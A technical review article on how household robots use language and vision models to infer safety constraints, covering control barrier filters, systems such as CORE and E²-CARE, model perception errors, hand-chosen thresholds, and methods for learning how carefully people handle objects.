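
The robot first needs a map of the objects around it. The software takes 50 to 200 colour-and-depth images, cuts each image into objects, and merges pieces from different viewpoints that match in shape and appearance. Each object becomes a cloud of points in space with a label, such as "laptop".

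The software then queries a language model, GPT-4o, about each object in turn. The query describes the scene, names the thing in the gripper and names the object. The answers produce three types of constraint:

- A spatial constraint forbids a position relative to an object. For a cup of water and a laptop, the answer is "above".
- A behavioural constraint is either "caution" or "no caution", and it sets how slowly the gripper must approach the forbidden region.
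- A pose constraint limits how far and how fast the gripper may rotate, so that the water stays in the cup.

A dry sponge gets none of these. The arm may carry it over the laptop at any angle.

To turn "above" into geometry, the software copies the laptop's points, places the copy higher than the arm can reach, and fits a smooth block around both. The barrier function is zero on the surface of the block and grows outside it. Brunke and colleagues wrote 12 such relations, including "under" and "around". They fit separate blocks to the laptop's keyboard and screen, because one block around both would forbid a lot of empty space.

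A "caution" label multiplies α by a number between 0 and 1. In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues changed α from h² to h²/4, which cut the cup's maximum approach speed to a quarter at any distance. The same change in the kitchen might lower a gain of 1 to 0.25. At 20 centimetres from the laptop's column of air, the mug could then approach at up to 5 centimetres per second instead of 20.

The limit on tilting is weaker than the other two. Brunke and colleagues built it as a penalty because a strict limit could leave the filter with no permitted movement. The penalty discourages tilting, but the filter may still tilt the cup to satisfy everything else. The median rotation speed was 75% lower with the cup of water than with the sponge. That is probably enough for a half-full cup of cold water, but a designer would want to test it with a full mug of hot tea.

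GPT-4o identified constraints much more accurately when the software asked about them one at a time. Brunke and colleagues tested it against just over 50 correct constraints they had written for a range of objects and scenes. When GPT-4o had to list every constraint at once, it found 78% of them, and only 29% of those it listed were correct. When it answered one question at a time, it found 99%, and 60% of those it listed were correct. Finding nearly every constraint is the right priority when a robot carries hot tea, but two in five of the constraints listed were unnecessary, and each of those can slow the robot or send it on a detour. The 99% may also overstate how well the method would work on new examples, because Brunke and colleagues adjusted the wording of their questions on this same set until the answers were accurate enough.

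The experiment on the real arm recorded 40 movements with each of three setups. With the cup of water near a laptop and books, the arm broke at least one constraint 59% of the time without a filter and 42% of the time with a filter that only prevented collisions. With the full filter, it broke no constraints in any of the 40 movements. This is strong evidence that the filter enforces the constraints it receives, but the experiment didn't test whether those constraints were right, because it only counted violations of constraints that the system itself had generated.

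The filter also worked on movements that a learned model had chosen. In a real kitchen, it stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove. It didn't slow people down in a small user study, where those steering the arm completed 132 transfers an hour with the filter and 120 without it.

Brunke and colleagues tested only scenes in which nothing moved except what the robot was moving. If an adult slides the laptop along the counter after the robot has made its map, the filter will protect an empty patch of counter and let the robot carry the tea over the laptop. The software also needs the right name for what the robot is carrying. A query about "a mug" may well return fewer constraints than one about "a mug of hot tea".

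The 12 hand-written relations are another restriction, because a hazard that fits none of them can't be turned into a geometric limit. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) try to avoid hand-written relations by training a filter that takes the constraint as a sentence. The filter reduced violations in picking, wiping and stacking tasks, but it only partly generalized to constraints it wasn't trained on.

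### The same skill with a different tool

The right constraints depend on the robot's body and what it is holding, as well as the room. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment Meets Environment*, study robots that feed, bathe, groom and cook for people with limited mobility. Their system, E²-CARE, uses the same skills everywhere but changes the constraints on them. If somebody approaches while the robot is cutting with a knife, the robot backs away and turns the blade aside. If its gripper is empty or nobody is close, it has no constraint on orientation. A robot feeding someone in front of a television keeps out of the space between the person and the screen.

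E²-CARE's map, unlike the one in Brunke and colleagues' system, includes people and the robot's own parts and tools. Each constraint specifies a part of the robot, a thing in the scene, a quantity to measure (a distance, region, orientation or speed), a rule and a threshold. One example is "Keep the robot at least 0.1 metres from the human."

The system divides constraints into hard and soft. Designers write the hard ones in advance, such as joint limits and a minimum distance from people, and the filter may never break them. A language model proposes the soft ones for each task, and the filter may break them, with a penalty that grows with the size of the violation. This keeps a bad suggestion from leaving the robot unable to move. But the constraint on where the knife points is presumably soft too, so the filter could break it when the arm runs out of room. The hard distance in the knife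 example is only 10 centimetres, so the robot would still need a certified separation distance as well. For the tea robot, "never above a child" ought to be a hard constraint, even though a model has to recognise the child.

Wu and colleagues tested the system in 130 simulated homes. Given a perfect map, the language model found 89% to 95% of the constraints that human annotators had listed, depending on the task, and 86% to 91% of its proposals were correct. With one type of arm and ordinary perception, the robot satisfied all its constraints 96% of the time when feeding someone who was watching television, but only 66% of the time when bathing someone in bed. Perfect perception raised the bathing figure to 74%, so better cameras alone would not solve the problem. With fixed skills and no adapted constraints, the figure was between 31% and 46% across the eight scenarios.

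The same comparison included Brunke and colleagues' method, which satisfied the constraints 43% to 72% of the time. Wu and colleagues report that it often failed to account for people and sometimes generated so many needless constraints that no movement satisfied them all and the arm stopped. The comparison is a little unfair, because the older method was built for still scenes without people.

The choice of arm also affected the results. The best arm satisfied its constraints about 90% of the time, while two arms with more restricted joints did so about 55% of the time. It was harder to keep a bulky arm from blocking the user's view. A manufacturer that moves its software to a new arm therefore cannot assume that the old safety results still apply.

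Wu and colleagues also ran a user study with five people aged 20 to 26 in each scenario. At a shared meal, participants rated the robot as safer and its behaviour as more appropriate when it adapted its constraints. For safety, nobody tried the version without constraints while the robot held a knife. A designer cannot learn much from five young adults about how a frail person would feel, so the simulations are more useful than the user study.

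### Reading signs, cones and floors

A robot that drives or walks needs to know which parts of the floor to avoid. The system that Ravichandran and colleagues built for this, CORE, gives a VLM a small vocabulary for describing them. Each statement, which they call a predicate, pairs one of four operators with a kind of object:

| Predicate | What it marks | How the software finds it in the image |
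|---|---|---|
| ON(floor) | A surface meant for travel | Takes the floor's pixels |
| NEAR(desk) | A solid object to avoid hitting | Takes the desk's pixels |
| AROUND(sign) | An object with danger or personal space around it | Widens the sign's outline |
| BETWEEN(cone) | A row of objects that closes off an area | Fills in the space between the cones |

The software then subtracts the unsafe areas from the safe ones and places what remains on a floor map. In the kitchen, the VLM might mark ON(floor) as safe and NEAR(island) and AROUND(toddler) as unsafe. The map is flat, so it could not represent "above the laptop". A home robot with wheels and an arm would also need something like Brunke and colleagues' method.

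The map consists of squares 20 centimetres wide. Each depth measurement that lands in a square counts as safe or unsafe, and the software estimates the probability that the square is safe as

safe measurements / (safe measurements + unsafe measurements)

The robot may enter a square if the result is at least 0.5. With 12 safe measurements and 8 unsafe ones, the result is 0.6, so the robot may enter. The barrier function h is the distance to the nearest forbidden square, and the filter applies α(h) = 0.25h. As long as the robot is in an allowed square, stopping satisfies the condition, so the filter always has at least one command it can allow.

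The formula behaves more like a vote than the probability it resembles, and the votes are not independent, because one wrong answer from the VLM can mislabel hundreds of points in the same image.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE on 12 simulated tasks in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area, with five runs of each. In half of the tasks, the planned route led somewhere the robot should not go, such as through a line of cones or within a metre of a working forklift. In the other half, the planned route was fine and the filter only had to leave it unchanged.

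| Filter | Where its rules come from | Safe routes completed | Unsafe routes prevented | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry only | Positions of obstacles | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 50.0% |
| No online context | A language model, before the run | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 55.0% |
| CORE | A VLM, during the run | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 95.0% |
| Given the right rules | The experimenters | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 98.3% |

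The 50.0% for geometry alone follows from the test's design, since a filter that ignores meaning passes every safe task and fails every unsafe one. The number of unsafe routes prevented is more telling, at 5 for rules written before the run and 28 for CORE. The prewritten rules covered obvious hazards such as warning signs but little else, so most of CORE's benefit came from looking at the scene during the run.

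In one hospital run where CORE failed, the VLM correctly listed a bin and a table as obstacles but left out a wet-floor sign that was plainly visible in the image, and wrote in its justification that there were no hazards. In other failed runs, the VLM identified the hazard too late to keep the robot out of it.

In the 30 runs on the four-legged robot, CORE succeeded 86.6% of the time, with the same rate on safe and unsafe routes. Geometry alone again scored 50.0%. Most of the additional failures came from misplaced boundaries or undetected objects.

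The boundaries may be misplaced partly because AROUND widens an outline by a fixed number of pixels, however far away the object is. The software uses a 50-pixel brush, which adds about 25 pixels on each side if it makes one pass. With the real robot's camera, 25 pixels correspond to about 14 centimetres at a distance of 3 metres and 32 centimetres at 7 metres. The robot would leave less space around a person when it sees them from nearby than when it sees them from farther away. A designer could fix this by widening the region in metres on the floor map.

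### What the safety theorem assumes

CORE also comes with a theorem about the chance that the robot ever enters an unsafe region. It concerns hazards that the robot has not yet detected, and it tracks the quantity

D = c / (r + ℓ)

where r is the distance to the nearest undetected hazard and c and ℓ are positive constants. D is small when the hazard is far away and rises to c/ℓ when the robot reaches it. Ravichandran and colleagues use c = 1 and ℓ = 0.1, so reaching a hazard means D = 10.

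Each new observation gives the robot another chance to detect the hazard, which lowers the expected value of D. The robot must collect observations fast enough to keep that expected value at or below 1. By Ville's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and whose expected value never rises has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching ten times its starting value. The robot therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever entering an undetected unsafe region during a run.

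That figure depends on several assumptions. The robot must start with clear space around it, and a new observation must never mark the spot where the robot is standing as unsafe. The designer must also know a lower bound on the chance of detecting a hazard from each distance. Ravichandran and colleagues measured 85% on their test images and used 75% to be careful. With a top speed of 0.35 m/s and an answer about every 3 seconds, they counted three observations over 4 metres.

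If each observation has an independent 25% chance of missing the hazard, the robot misses it three times in a row 1.6% of the time. (The certified 10% is higher partly because the theorem also penalises late detection.) But misses are often not independent. A VLM that overlooks a particular sign because of its colour or the lighting may overlook it in every image. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the opposite extreme, in which the VLM always fails in a quarter of situations and never in the rest. The guarantee then falls from 90% to 75%.

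The calculation also doesn't quite match the tested robot. In closed-loop tests, the VLM took 4.4 seconds on average to answer, so it could complete only two answers while the robot travelled 4 metres, and the chance of missing a hazard both times is 6.3%. The software also discards depth measurements from closer than 3 metres, because nearby objects block the camera's view of the wider scene. It would therefore have discarded the measurements for two of the calculation's three observations, which take place at about 2.7 and 1.3 metres. In a kitchen, it would discard most depth measurements, because nearly everything is within 3 metres.

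The theorem is still useful because it shows a designer what to measure: how often the model detects a hazard, how long detection takes, and how far the robot travels in that time. The 90% rate would be unacceptable in a home, where a robot that ran ten errands a day could meet it and still enter an unsafe region once a day. Thirty runs on a real robot are far too few to confirm a much better rate.

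### Delay in reading the scene

The filter in CORE updates ten times a second, but it enforces the map it currently has, so a new hazard has no effect until the VLM has produced an answer. Ravichandran and colleagues compared five openly available models on 100 images, and the table adds how far a robot would travel while waiting for one answer.

| Model | Correct answers | Time per answer | Distance at 1 m/s | Distance at 0.35 m/s |
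|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 75.0% | 2.2 s | 2.2 m | 0.8 m |
| Llava 13B | 0.0% | 2.7 s | 2.7 m | 0.9 m |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0% | 4.1 s | 4.1 m | 1.4 m |
| Llava 34B | 52.5% | 6.0 s | 6.0 m | 2.1 m |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 75.0% | 26.6 s | 26.6 m | 9.3 m |

Llava 13B scored zero because it never produced output in the required format. CORE uses Gemma 3 27B, the most accurate of the five. At 1 m/s, the home robot would cross the four-metre kitchen before that model finished assessing the first image. If an adult put a laptop on the counter 1.5 metres ahead of the mug, the robot would have to be moving at less than 0.37 m/s to get the model's answer before the mug reached the laptop, even if it could stop instantly.

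Asking for less output saves time but can reduce accuracy. When Gemma 3 27B did not have to write a justification, it answered in 2.8 seconds, but its accuracy fell from 91% to 61% on safe areas and from 85% to 77% on unsafe areas. The quicker version therefore mostly made the robot too cautious. Removing the instructions on when to use each operator saved no time and reduced accuracy on unsafe areas to 80%.

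These models are old, and a newer one of the same size would probably do better. A more promising remedy is to ask the model a much narrower question. Chen and Chandra (2026), in *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, ask a small VLM how strongly the robot should yield to what is in front of it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The software averages the possible first digits of the answer, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, so it doesn't have to wait for the model to write a reply. This takes 0.158 seconds, in which a robot moving at 1 m/s travels about 16 centimetres, and the filter keeps running sixty times a second in the meantime.

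The score directly sets the gain of the barrier function. In simulation, the robot left 0.405 metres more room for a person than for a harmless object of the same size in the same place, while three methods that used only geometry treated the two alike. Its path past the harmless object was 1.4% longer than with geometry alone. A fixed gain low enough to give the person similar room made that path 5.0% longer. The extra room also prevented some collisions when the person unexpectedly started walking.

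Chen and Chandra's design follows the tighten-only rule. The robot's speed and its distance from obstacles set a maximum gain, and the VLM can only lower it. But if the VLM's latest score is more than 1.8 seconds old, the software ignores it and returns to the maximum. A robot whose VLM has crashed would become less careful around a person. In a home with a toddler, falling back to the lowest gain until the VLM recovers would be safer.

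A single score for the whole scene also loses a lot of information. It can slow the robot near the counter, but it can't stop the robot from moving the mug over the laptop. The small model hardly distinguishes people from objects. It gave a barrel 0.479, a person 0.513 and a hospital bed 0.553. On five matched pairs of images, the average gap between person and object was 0.14 for the small model and 0.80 for GPT-5.6. However, Chen and Chandra found frontier models still too slow for their robot.

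Wu and colleagues deal with delay by doing the slow reasoning before each skill starts. Mapping the scene, removing irrelevant objects and generating constraints take about five seconds. While the arm moves, a lightweight detector finds people in about 4 milliseconds, and the filter runs in less than one. This suits the tea errand fairly well. The robot could assess the kitchen while picking up the mug, then track the adult continuously on the way across. It would react quickly to a toddler walking into view, but it would not account for a laptop that someone put down halfway through the errand until the next skill.

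### How often models misread a picture

A fast answer also has to be right, and current models still misread pictures that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, more than half of them with images. In one image of several coffee mugs, the model has to count the mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. Models from more than one company got it wrong, and a robot could make the same mistake when it has to tell hot tea from cold.

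The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model answered all four variants correctly on each of four tries. On that measure, the five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Models repeatedly made mistakes when objects were partly hidden.

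*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) finds a similar pattern in 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models. Perception accounted for 53% of the failures. The two largest single causes were missing a decisive visual cue (21%), as with the wet-floor sign in the hospital, and misidentifying an object, person or role (20%).

These figures do not give the error rate in an ordinary kitchen, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, which makes their set harder for models than a random sample of scenes. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly. In *FlowBench* (2026), models did better than people at judging which objects are near. GPT-6 Astra answered 85.6% of these questions correctly, compared with 71.3% for people, although models and people answered different subsets. The best current models probably see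 a kitchen about as well as a person who glances at it once, but a person carrying tea keeps looking and notices when something seems wrong.

A robot can also look again, but this corrects only some errors. Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the models' unreliability to questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts, and the other half to questions where its answers varied. Repeating a query and taking the majority answer, as Brunke and colleagues do, can correct answers that vary but not errors the model makes every time. The same dependence between misses weakens CORE's theorem. A second model is not a fully independent check either, since 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant in one group of questions about spatial relations.

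When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its reliability rose by only 3 percentage points on vision tasks, compared with 42 on mathematical and algorithmic tasks. A designer who has to choose between giving the model more time to reason and giving it a second viewpoint should probably choose the second viewpoint.

### Thresholds that designers choose by hand

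Even a model that read every scene correctly and instantly would not determine how careful the robot should be. CORE's VLM identifies where the robot should be careful, but the designers set the degree of caution by fixing the cut-off at 0.5 and the gain at 0.25. Ravichandran and colleagues give no derivation for either number, and both are the same for every hazard.

A cut-off of 0.5 makes sense if entering a hazardous square is as bad as taking a needless detour around a safe one. That might be reasonable for a patch of grass, but it is clearly wrong for the floor around a toddler, where 8 unsafe measurements out of 20 should be more than enough to keep a robot with hot tea away. The gain has the same problem. Doubling it to 0.5 would let the robot approach at 0.2 m/s from 0.4 metres and still satisfy the barrier condition, so we can't use the condition to decide which gain is careful enough.

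The other systems also use numbers like these. Brunke and colleagues cut the approach speed to a quarter in their demonstration, but their method would equally allow a half or a tenth. Chen and Chandra let a VLM adjust the gain continuously, but they use a hand-made curve to convert its score into a gain. With plenty of space and the robot at its top speed, that curve gives a gain of about 0.22 for a cardboard box, 0.16 for a barrel and 0.15 for a person. (These gains are not comparable with CORE's, because Chen and Chandra's barrier function uses squared distance.) A different curve would change the gap between barrels and people even if the scores stayed the same.

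Some hand-set numbers do no harm because they only mark an outer bound. Hong, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*, fix the largest angle to which their pouring robot may tilt a container, and their software rejects any request beyond it before the arm moves. Such a bound only has to be safe in the worst case. The 0.5 and the 0.25 are harder to set because they determine the robot's everyday behaviour in every room, so a designer would do better to estimate them from how people behave around similar hazards.

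Stricter numbers can also make the robot stop for obstacles that do not exist. Some of CORE's failures on safe routes happened because errors in depth measurement put such obstacles on the map and blocked the robot's path. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 would forbid any square in which more than a tenth of the measurements were unsafe. The robot would keep further from the toddler, but these errors would also stop it more often.

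## Learn how careful people are

A person carrying tea across a kitchen intuitively chooses how fast to walk and how far to stay from obstacles. Instead of guessing a gain or a cut-off for a robot, a designer can try to measure what people choose. The evidence can come from how people move, the state they leave a room in, or what they say they want from a robot. These sources sometimes disagree, so the designer has to decide which to trust. The designer also has to decide whether the robot should copy people's care at all.

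### Care that shows in a person's movements

If someone carries a mug slowly and evenly, it is probably full, and a robot could work this out without seeing inside it. Lastrico, Carfi and colleagues (2021), in *From Movement Kinematics to Object Properties*, tested whether video alone is enough. They trained a small neural network on recordings of 14 volunteers moving glasses in front of iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. Some glasses were filled to the brim with water, and the others held only coins. Fifteen times a second, the software uses images from a low-resolution camera to estimate how fast things are moving, without trying to identify the glass. When the movement ends, the network classifies the resulting speed curve as "careful" or "not careful".

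Eleven new people then moved glasses whose weights matched across the two groups, so the network couldn't use weight to tell the groups apart. The network was most accurate when columns on the table stood in the way, answering correctly 81.3% of the time. With shelves like those in the training recordings, it was right 65.3% of the time, although it had scored 95% on recordings that the researchers had cut to length beforehand. On a clear table, where the glasses travelled only about 40 centimetres, it recognised 2.5% of the careful movements.

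On the clear table, careful and ordinary movements did not differ significantly in duration or in the shape of their speed curves. Lastrico and colleagues suggest that either the volunteers took no special care over such a short distance, or speed alone does not reveal care and the robot would also need to follow their gaze. If an adult slid a full mug along the counter to make room, this system would probably classify the movement as careless.

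Most of the errors were dangerous because the network classified careful movements as ordinary. With the shelves, it recognised 92.6% of ordinary movements but only 38.1% of careful ones. When it classified a movement as careful, it was right about 85% of the time, both with the shelves and with the columns. A robot can therefore add caution when the network's output is "careful" and ignore the output "not careful", which fits the rule that inferred caution may only tighten certified limits.

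People also differ in how they handle ordinary things. An earlier paper, *Careful with That! Observation of Human Movements to Estimate Objects Properties* (Lastrico, Carfi and colleagues, 2021), trained a model on 14 volunteers at a time and tested it on the fifteenth, with about 90% accuracy. One volunteer took a median of 2.04 seconds to move glasses without water, compared with 1.47 seconds for everyone else. For that person, accuracy fell to 77% with the robot's camera and 52% with motion capture, and a robot in their home would treat nearly everything as fragile.

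Later work came closer to the tea errand. In *Expressing and Inferring Action Carefulness in Human-to-Robot Handovers* (Lastrico, Duarte and colleagues, 2023), 15 people handed cups to a robot arm. Half the cups were empty and half were nearly full to the brim. Handing over a full cup took 2.3 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 for an empty one. People moved more slowly even while reaching for a full cup, before they touched it. To detect carefulness, the study used a classifier from *The Role of Object Physical Properties in Human Handover Actions* (Duarte, Billard and Santos-Victor, 2023), which had studied people passing cups to each other. The classifier labelled 79% of full-cup handovers as careful and 60% of empty-cup handovers as not careful. People can be careful with empty cups too, so a better classifier may not improve the second figure much.

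The robot usually identified a full cup about a second before the handover ended, early enough to prepare a gentler movement. Lastrico and colleagues still chose the arm's movements themselves, because mistaking a full cup for an empty one could cause a spill. People spent 44.4 seconds on their own part of a four-cup round when the arm moved full cups slowly and empty ones quickly, compared with 49.5 seconds when it always moved at one speed. Most questionnaire answers showed no preference between the two, so people may benefit from well-judged care without noticing it.

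Speed curves give little information about how hard to grip an object. *Human-Centric Grasp State Assessment* (2026) points out that a force that holds a firm object securely may crush a soft one, while a gentler force may let the object slip. Even a force that breaks nothing can leave food looking or feeling worse than its owner would accept. The paper therefore tries to teach a robot how people judge a grasp on each object, rather than relying on a designer to set a force threshold for each one.

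### From distances to a risk field

A classifier that outputs "careful" or "not careful" doesn't tell a planner how far to keep a mug from a laptop. Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, estimate a risk that varies with distance and with the pair of objects. They start from Bayes' rule, which combines what one believed beforehand with what one has observed:

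P(safe | closer than d, pair) = P(closer than d | safe, pair) × P(safe | pair) / P(closer than d | pair)

The prior, P(safe | pair), is the probability that the two objects are safe together regardless of distance. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues used ChatGPT 5 to produce 338 categories of household objects and rate about 60,000 pairs from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe), with a reason such as spillage or fire. The robot matches each object it sees to the nearest category and looks up the pair's rating.

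The likelihood, P(closer than d | safe, pair), is estimated from seven videos of one participant moving objects around other objects on a table. Each video lasts between 30 seconds and two minutes. For each pair, the software records how often the held object was within each distance of the other. If the participant never brought a cup within 20 centimetres of a laptop, the likelihood is zero at any smaller distance. A small network learns to predict these curves from the objects' appearance, so it can also estimate curves for pairs that are not in the videos. The videos yielded 648,000 training examples, but because these are slices of only seven recordings, they contain much less independent evidence than 648,000 separate observations would.

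Calculating the last term, P(closer than d | pair), would require recording unsafe behaviour too, which Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid. They argue that a robot arm can put anything anywhere, so distances do not depend on what the objects are until task and safety are considered. This assumption lets them drop the term. They then multiply the likelihood by the prior and treat one minus the product as the risk. The result can rank situations, but its absolute value has no physical meaning, so a risk of 0.7 does not mean that something goes wrong seven times in ten. It also leaves out how bad the harm would be, except where that influenced ChatGPT's rating.

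Multiplying the two terms makes the robot too cautious when the prior is low. If ChatGPT's rating gives a prior of zero, the product is zero even with the objects at opposite ends of the room. Chen and colleagues therefore raise the prior with distance:

corrected prior = 1 − e^(−λd) × (1 − prior)

They set λ to 0.5, with d in metres. Suppose the prior for tea and a laptop is 0.2. At 0.3 metres, e^(−0.15) is 0.86, and 1 − 0.86 × 0.8 is about 0.31. At 2 metres, e^(−1) is 0.37, and the corrected prior is about 0.71. They chose λ by hand, and other values give quite different results for the same pair:

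| λ | At 0.3 m | At 1 m | At 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The choice of λ affects where the robot can move the mug. In the robot experiments, Chen and colleagues kept the held object out of any region where the product was below a threshold of 0.1. Suppose the participant had held the cup within 0.3 metres of the laptop for 20% of the time. With λ at 0.5, the product at that distance is 0.31 × 0.2, or 0.06, so the robot has to keep the mug farther away. With λ at 2, the product is 0.11, so the robot may bring the mug that close. The method replaces some of the designer's guesses with data, but the clearance still depends on λ and the threshold, which were both set by hand.

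### How the risk field compares with people's judgement

Chen and colleagues compared their risk model with 17 people who watched videos of a cup moving towards five places on a shelf and five in a kitchen. They report that the model's choices of the most and least risky places matched people's in both scenes. The "thinking" version of ChatGPT 5 matched people in 9 of 12 attempts, and the "thinking" version of Gemini 3 did so in 6 of 12. The comparison favours the risk model because it received the first and last ten frames of each video, while the language models received only the first and last frame.

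The shelf scores are also inconsistent. The language models got a point for choosing the notepad's shelf as the safest, but the risk model also got a point for choosing the shelf with the stationery. Unless people rated those two shelves equally, the risk model should have scored three out of four. It did identify the laptop as the riskiest place in both scenes, which matters more for the tea errand.

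In a second test, 14 people rated how risky a robot arm's movements were in 16 set-ups, giving 224 ratings per method. The test compared a simple planner that used the risk field with a VLA, another learned policy, and a person steering the arm by remote control. Both learned policies were trained on about 30 demonstrations.

| Who or what chose the path | Best rating | Best or second-best rating |
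|---|---|---|
| Planner with the risk field | 134 of 224 | 196 of 224 |
| Person steering the arm | 62 of 224 | 191 of 224 |
| Other learned policy | 14 of 224 | 29 of 224 |
| VLA | 13 of 224 | 31 of 224 |

Thirty demonstrations are few for a VLA, so the bottom row is weak evidence of what such models can do with more training. Raters gave their best mark to the planner more than twice as often as to the person, yet the planner's paths differed from the person's about as much as the VLA's did. Raters apparently approved of more clearance than the person steering the arm had left. The ratings were only about risk, though, so a planner that took needlessly long detours could have scored just as well.

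### What people go out of their way to avoid

Distances from seven videos give a degree of risk, but researchers have also tried to infer outright prohibitions from people's behavior. If a person repeatedly passes up a quicker route, something probably rules it out. Scobee and Sastry (2019) turn this idea into a calculation in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the robot already knows the person's goal, such as crossing the room quickly, and look for the constraints that best explain whatever behavior the goal doesn't.

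Their model of a person is someone who usually, but not always, picks the best route. The probability of a route is proportional to e^R, where R is its reward. Suppose there are three ways to carry tea along a counter, and the reward is minus the time in seconds:

| Route | Reward | Probability with no constraint | Probability if "over the laptop" is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | −2 | 0.67 | 0 |
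| In front of the laptop | −3 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Around by the table | −4 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

The robot watches an adult carry tea five times, always in front of the laptop. With no constraint, the chance of seeing this is 0.24 to the fifth power, or about 0.0009. Forbidding the route over the laptop raises the chance to 0.73 to the fifth power, or 0.21, roughly 240 times higher. Forbidding the route by the table instead would raise it by a factor of only 1.6, because a hurried person would seldom have gone that way. The laptop constraint is the better explanation. In general, the best constraint is the one that rules out the most probable behaviour without ruling out anything the person did.

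As *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, Scobee and Sastry start with no constraints and keep adding the one that raises the likelihood most. This can add too many constraints. Once the laptop route is ruled out, forbidding the table route as well would raise the likelihood from 0.21 to 1, and the robot would conclude that only one way along the counter was permitted. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the method with a penalty on the number of constraints, which discourages such additions. This method also depends on a number set by hand, the size of the penalty.

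A more serious difficulty is that the robot can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. If the adult carries tea around the laptop five times and over it the sixth time, this method can no longer teach the robot to avoid the laptop. Constraints that people generally respect, with occasional lapses, are close to the normal case for a home robot, but Scobee and Sastry leave them to future work.

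The method also needs a good model of what people would do if there were nothing to avoid. Without one, the robot could mistake a habit for a prohibition. In one test, Scobee and Sastry built this model from recordings of people walking through an empty space, then looked for a new obstacle in later recordings. A home robot would need something similar, perhaps recordings of the same adult carrying a dry sponge along the same counter.

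### What an unbroken vase shows

A robot that has just arrived in a house hasn't seen anyone act there, but it can still learn from how people have left the house. They have been acting in it for a long time, so its present state partly reflects what they care about. Shah and colleagues developed this idea in 2019 in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*.

Suppose a vase stands on the floor, on the shortest path between two doors. A robot must reach the far door, and nobody has mentioned the vase. The robot sees that the vase is unbroken and considers two explanations: the people who live there care about the vase and walk around it, or they don't care and walk straight ahead. At first, the robot treats these as equally likely.

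It then works out how likely an unbroken vase would be under each explanation. Suppose people have crossed the room 30 times since the vase arrived. Somebody who doesn't care about the vase has a 10% chance of knocking it over on each crossing, and somebody who does has a 0.1% chance. The vase would survive 30 careless crossings with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, and 30 careful ones with probability 0.999³⁰, or about 97%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the household cares is now 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.04), or about 96%, so the robot should go around the vase.

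The full calculation replaces the two explanations with many possible sets of preferences, and for each it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the present room:

P(room | preferences) = sum of P(history | preferences) over every history that ends in this room

The intact vase is evidence that people are careful only because it would probably have broken if they weren't. After a single crossing, the chance that the household cares would be just 53%. A vase in a corner where nobody walks would survive either way, so the robot would learn nothing from it. The robot would also learn nothing from a rug on the direct path, which stays whole whether people care about it or not, and has no reason to avoid walking on the rug.

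A working laptop on the kitchen counter is some evidence that people keep drinks away from it, if they often carry drinks past. Mugs pushed to the back of the counter, a catch on the cupboard under the sink and a gate on the stairs would be more useful evidence. All three suggest that a toddler lives there, even if the robot's camera has never seen one.

This evidence has gaps. The robot doesn't see the laptop that somebody ruined last year and replaced, so the surviving objects make the household look more careful than it was. It can't see past scalds either, because they leave no lasting mark on a kitchen. The robot also has to know how long people have used the room and how easily things in it break, and the figures of 30 crossings and 10% above are only guesses. Some things stay where they are through neglect, so a mug that has stood at the counter's edge since breakfast doesn't show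 that anybody wants mugs there.

### How fast and how close people want a robot to come

Asking people is more direct. Oechsner, Leusmann and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Perceived Danger on Proxemics in Human-Robot Object Handovers*, built a kitchen in a laboratory and had a robot arm on a ceiling rail bring objects to 48 people. For each of nine objects and for an empty gripper, participants set the arm's speed and stopping distance with two sliders, watched it approach, and repeated this until they felt comfortable. Each object had a danger score from 0 to 100, based on an earlier survey of how dangerous people thought it would be in a robot's hands.

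People wanted more dangerous objects to arrive more slowly and to stop farther away. Straight lines fitted the results fairly well:

speed in cm/s = 73.3 − 0.105 × danger score

distance in cm = 15.2 + 0.144 × danger score

| Object | Danger score | Preferred speed | Preferred distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge | 7.4 | 72.5 cm/s | 16 cm |
| Coffee cup | 34.7 | 69.7 cm/s | 20 cm |
| Chef's knife | 70.8 | 65.9 cm/s | 25 cm |

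The effects are statistically clear but small. People gave a chef's knife 9 centimetres more room than a sponge and made it arrive 9% more slowly. The apparatus may partly explain why the effects are small. The arm could only move at between 44 and 76 cm/s, and many people chose speeds near the top, so they may have wanted a larger difference than the sliders allowed. The arm also held the knife with its handle towards the person and moved in the same straight line every time, which probably made it less alarming than a robot in a busy kitchen.

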